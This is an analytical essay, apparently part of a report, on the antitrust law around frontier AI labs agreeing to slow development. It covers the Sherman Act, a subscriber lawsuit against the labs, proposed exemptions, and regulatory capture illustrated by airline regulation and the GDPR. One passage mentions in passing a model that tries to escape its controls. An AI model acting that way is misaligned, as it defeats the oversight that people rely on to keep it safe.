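In 2026, OpenAI shelved a release, and Anthropic appears to have delayed a major training run. Each company acted alone, for reasons connected with its own models. A lab that holds back for such reasons may resume as soon as it solves its own problems or a rival gets too far ahead.

Six companies also signed the Accord and later accepted deadlines, which is real evidence of agreement. But they agreed on supervision, which each can carry out without slowing down. As of early December, no two labs had publicly committed to the same limit on speed or capability, so there was no pacing pact whose durability anyone could test.

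Less than twelve weeks passed between Amodei's September essay and the December meeting, which is too short a period to show much. Even the aluminium phosphide cartel, one of the quickest to fail, lasted almost a year, and Japan stayed in the Washington Treaty for more than twelve years before giving notice that it would leave. Meeting the Accord's first deadlines would require little sacrifice from the companies, so it would reveal little about how they would behave when tempted to break the Accord.

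In January, Anthropic will decide whether to extend its delay. If it is still dissatisfied with its safeguards and its rivals have moved ahead, it will give up more by extending the delay than it did by starting it. Extending it anyway would be stronger evidence of restraint than the first six weeks. It would be evidence of a pacing agreement only if another lab also waited and let someone check.

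## Antitrust law and regulatory capture

If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to wait together, they might be breaking American antitrust law, which protects competition by banning many agreements between rivals. If the agreement were illegal, the companies could not enforce it in court, and their customers could sue them for joining it.

### How the law treats a slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, which means courts will not consider any justification for them.

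Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a formal pause could fall into this category because the labs would be promising each other not to develop or release products. The law firm Holland & Knight gives a similar warning about pacing. No court has decided the question. The labs could reply that the pact would limit improvement, not output, because they would still sell their existing models. Courts usually reserve per se treatment for kinds of agreement they know well, and they have seen few like this one.

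The nearest precedents involve carmakers. In 1969 the US government accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. So regulators can treat an agreement as a cartel even if it restricts only technical progress. Unlike the carmakers, who held back technology that protected the public, the labs would say they were holding back dangerous technology.

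That defence might fail even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead expects judges to be equally unreceptive to the claim that competition in AI is too dangerous, but he says they might be more lenient if a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the labs.

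The legal risk also depends on how the labs organise a pause.

| Type of pause | What a lab commits to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself | Nothing | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Pausing when the auditor says so | Moderate, because one lab's failed test can stop another lab's work |
| The labs sign a pact with each other | Pausing together on agreed terms | High |
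| A law requires every lab to pause | Obeying the law | Very low |

Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to last. But as Felstead points out, they also help a plaintiff prove that the labs have an agreement. The private arrangements that can do the least about defection therefore carry the least antitrust risk.

### Partial protection for joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some joint ventures limited protection. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and partners that notify the government in time have to pay a successful plaintiff only its actual losses, not three times that amount. A joint laboratory for safety research could qualify. But the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict the partners' research outside the venture, as a pacing pact would.

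Since 2004 the Act has also covered organisations that write voluntary standards through open and balanced procedures, but not the companies that take part. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might therefore gain some protection if it gave outsiders a real say, but this would not protect OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

Companies have also lacked official guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines had described "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally object to a collaboration, according to *The "Safety" Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July.

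Restoring the old guidelines would help joint testing more than agreements on pacing. Their safety zone for research required at least three independent rivals outside the collaboration, so a pact that included most of the leading labs might not have qualified. None of the guidelines' safety zones covered agreements that were illegal per se.

### The suit against the labs

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first pacing essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the owner of Grok) and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of their models. They want an injunction and triple damages on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide.

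Price-fixing cases usually depend on secret meetings or leaked emails, but the plaintiffs challenging the AI slowdown pact rely on public statements and press reports, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis as acceptances. They also cite OpenAI's confirmation that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

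*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the subscribers allege a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that they pay the same price for a product that improves more slowly than it would under competition. If slower progress made a subscription worth $1 a month less to each of ten million customers, they would lose $120 million a year, and triple damages would come to $360 million. Under American antitrust law, a plaintiff can collect the whole sum from any one member of a conspiracy, so a small lab that joined a pact could end up paying for its larger partners.

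The plaintiffs concede that an agreement made in September could not yet have made the products noticeably worse, because models take months to develop. But they argue that it has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release new models. To prove damages, they would also have to show how good the models would have been without the agreement, which even the labs don't know.

Proving that an agreement exists may be even harder. Altman endorsed pacing and agreed to admit embedded evaluators, but he did not promise OpenAI's rivals any particular speed. Anthropic and Google also kept releasing models that autumn. But an illegal agreement does not have to be written down, and a court can infer one from what companies say and do.

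Stan reports that the plaintiffs also present statements by Amodei and Altman as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman had said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. But in the wording that Tom's Hardware quotes in *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, he was talking about giving the public confidence in AI safety, which a lab can do without slowing down.

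The case is still at an early stage. Koenig (2026) reports in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that SpaceXAI tried to leave the case and arbitrate its part, which the plaintiffs opposed. A judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other defendants, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That decision does not settle whether the companies agreed to slow down. When Levine updated his article in October, the first case conference was due on 23 December.

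Even a weak antitrust suit can discourage cooperation. If OpenAI delayed its next training run to match Anthropic's delay, it would show the reciprocity that helps rivals sustain restraint. Matching a rival is not illegal in itself, but the plaintiffs could cite the matching delays as further evidence of a deal. OpenAI's lawyers might therefore advise against matching the delay, even though doing so would make a pact more credible.

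The labs also face the opposite demand in court. Atkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* that in November several nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to stop them from developing advanced AI. A lab that wanted to satisfy both groups of plaintiffs would have to slow down without coordinating with anyone and risk falling behind its rivals.

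### Whether the labs need an exemption

Some senators had tried to reduce this risk before the suit. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that they had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, in an effort associated with Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff. How much such an exemption would help a pact depends on what it covers. If it covered only the exchange of information about dangers, labs could warn each other about a model that tried to escape its controls, but a promise to delay the next model would still be legally risky.

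Most current and former antitrust officials see no need for an exemption. An analysis published by Mondaq collects their statements. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from new rivals. His predecessor Lina Khan argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, invited labs with concerns to discuss them.

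The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of cooperation. Kanter is probably right that labs can legally share information about threats. In 2014 the agencies said that companies could exchange technical details of cyberattacks without much antitrust risk, and the next year Congress passed a narrow exemption for such exchanges. But the Mondaq analysis notes that discussing release dates or the pace of development is much closer to discussing output. Existing law may therefore allow a safety hotline but not an agreement on the pace of development.

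Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another doubted that the agencies are allowed to weigh safety against competition at all, given the Supreme Court's ruling in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*.

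Guidance would protect a pact less than an exemption would. It can indicate what the federal agencies are likely to prosecute, and judges may find it persuasive, but it does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. Official approval might have helped the labs defend themselves against the Buist suit, but it would not have stopped the subscribers from filing it.

Opponents of an exemption also distrust the motives behind the request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Lawmakers and smaller technology companies have asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest labs, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Altman's statement that OpenAI believes it can begin the safety work without an exemption gives these critics some support, but it does not show that labs could safely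 agree on a common speed.

There are alternatives to a general antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives the participants an antitrust defence. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. A president who thought AI dangerous enough might try to use it for an agreement to limit the pace of AI development, but Trump has called such fears a hoax. The labs can also lobby Congress together for a compulsory slowdown, because joint lobbying is generally lawful even when the companies would profit from the law they want.

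### How a safety rule can close a market

A compulsory rule would remove most of the antitrust problem, but it could still lead to regulatory capture. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, and that established firms particularly want control over the entry of new rivals.

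The process can start with a rule that costs every developer the same amount. Suppose audits, tests and legal advice cost each developer $20 million a year. This is 0.1% of revenue for a lab that earns $20 billion, but 40% for a start-up that earns $50 million. If the start-up would otherwise have made a $10 million profit, it now loses $10 million and has to close or sell itself. The large lab may earn back its $20 million from the start-up's former customers, so it can gain from a rule that raises its own costs.

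Control of the standards gives established firms a second advantage. Regulators need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the labs. The labs may then propose tests that suit their own methods, perhaps because they believe these are the best tests available. aicentral points out that a company helping to set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model passes it.

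In 1980 a fire-safety association was about to approve plastic conduit, a pipe that protects electrical wiring, in its model electrical code. American makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. Many local governments wrote the code into law, so the vote kept plastic conduit out of much of the market. A plastics manufacturer sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel interests had no immunity from antitrust law. An antitrust exemption that covered the writing of AI standards could take this remedy away from a small lab.

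A standard excludes rivals only if a law or important business partners require it. Once they do, fewer outsiders remain to challenge the rules, and the regulator depends even more on the companies it supervises. Those companies can then ask for weaker limits on themselves while keeping the barriers against newcomers.

A lab that asks for regulation may still be sincere. A company that fears a catastrophe might support the same bill as one that wants to keep rivals out. A rule's effect on new entrants is better evidence of regulatory capture than its supporters' stated motives.

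### Forty years of protected airlines

American airlines sought federal regulation in the 1930s. From 1938 a federal board, later called the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. It gave sixteen existing airlines permanent rights to the main routes. A newcomer had to prove that the public needed its service, and the existing airlines could object.

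The board approved none of the 79 applications it received between 1950 and 1974 from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic services. It did let some small local airlines serve minor routes, but the original group still carried about 90% of domestic traffic in the 1970s. Mergers had reduced that group to ten airlines by 1978.

The board had no power over airlines that flew only within a single state, so their fares give a rough idea of what its protection cost passengers. In the mid-1970s, a 338-mile flight between Los Angeles and San Francisco cost $18.75. A 399-mile flight between Boston and Washington, which the board regulated, cost $41.67, nearly twice as much per mile. California's good weather and busy routes explain some of the difference, but similar gaps in Texas suggest that regulation explains much of it.

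The board could also exempt agreements between airlines from antitrust law. In 1971 it let American, TWA and United agree to cut the number of flights on several long routes, over the Justice Department's objections. This resembles a pacing pact with official approval. The agreements continued until 1975, and no newcomer could take advantage of the cuts because the board controlled entry.

Regulation did not make the airlines consistently profitable, however. They could not compete on price, so they competed by adding flights and serving better meals, and often flew with almost half their seats empty. AI labs under a common limit might likewise compete on whatever the limit did not cover, as the naval powers did when they turned from battleships to cruisers.

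Congress ended controls on airline routes and fares in 1978, although most large airlines opposed the change. New airlines entered and fares fell. Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston later estimated that fares were about a fifth lower than they would have been under regulation. But many newcomers failed, and after further mergers four airlines now carry most domestic passengers. Regulation was therefore not the only cause of concentration.

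This case is strong evidence that a small group of firms can last for decades without becoming a monopoly if the state controls who may enter. Most cartels ended much sooner. It is weaker evidence about safety rules, because the board's powers over routes and fares were economic. A separate agency has been responsible for airline safety since 1958, and flying continued to become safer after 1978 even though new airlines could enter. A regulator can therefore set demanding safety standards without limiting the number of companies.

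### Concentration after Europe's data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began to enforce in May 2018, provides a test of how compliance costs affect a market when regulators don't directly control who can enter it. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after enforcement began, websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained market share.

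Much of this effect was temporary. By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers and their concentration had returned to roughly their earlier levels overall, though the change persisted in advertising. Christian Peukert and colleagues also found that Google lost less business than its smaller rivals and increased its share in advertising and analytics.

The law may have had a greater effect on companies that did not yet exist. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of them to leave and halved the number of new apps. Many of the apps that left had few users, so their loss may not have mattered much. The drop in new apps is more worrying, because some might have become serious competitors.

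These studies support the claim that costly rules can favour large firms, but they concern markets with thousands of small businesses, where the cost of a lawyer can decide whether a product is worth launching. A company that can spend billions of dollars on chips and research will not usually abandon a frontier model because of a $20 million audit. At the frontier, control of the standards is therefore probably a greater danger than the cost of complying with them.

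### Exempting smaller developers

Lawmakers can avoid some of these costs by exempting companies below a certain size. The GDPR did little of this, but the proposed FRONTIER Act would do more. WLRN reports that the bill would base audit requirements on a company's revenue and resources. Developers of frontier models would have to publish information about them, report safety incidents and undergo independent reviews. Companies that only use other developers' models would have the lightest duties, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In September, the bill's sponsor hoped for a hearing in November.

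In the earlier example, a threshold of $1 billion in revenue would spare the start-up the $20 million cost, so critics are wrong that safety regulation must crush small companies. But a successful company will eventually reach the threshold and have to meet standards that its larger rivals may have helped to write. Some companies may also stay just below the threshold or sell themselves to a larger lab before reaching it.

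Thresholds based on company size create a more basic problem for a pacing rule. A small company that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model would be exempt while the largest labs waited. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover that company and be fairer to a large company whose models are not dangerous, but someone would first have to test the models.

### Forbidding the pact or protecting it

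If the law continues to discourage labs from agreeing on a pace, they can still slow down separately, but racing becomes more attractive. Merging does too, since a single company can set its pace without an agreement with a competitor. Many American manufacturers merged after the Sherman Act banned their cartels.

A merger would be harder today than in 1899. If two of three equal labs combined, the new company would have two-thirds of the market. Under their 2023 guidelines, the antitrust agencies generally presume that a merger is harmful if it gives one firm more than 30% of the market and noticeably increases concentration. A lab might still be allowed to buy a rival that was about to fail. At first, banning a pact would therefore be more likely to lead to a race than to a merger, though mergers would become easier once some labs ran out of money.

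An antitrust exemption for the pact would make the labs' restraint more durable by letting them make commitments, inspect each other and punish defection. But if the same agreement let them decide who could enter the market or which tests a newcomer must pass, it could also entrench their market position. Ferguson's warning about a moat applies most strongly to this kind of exemption.

A law that limited every developer's pace but left entry open would reduce both dangers, because it would make the slowdown lawful without giving the labs control over it. But Congress would have to keep the regulator independent and let newcomers challenge its standards in court. Even then, the same limit for everyone would tend to preserve the labs' current ranking, because a lab that was behind could not lawfully go faster than the leader.
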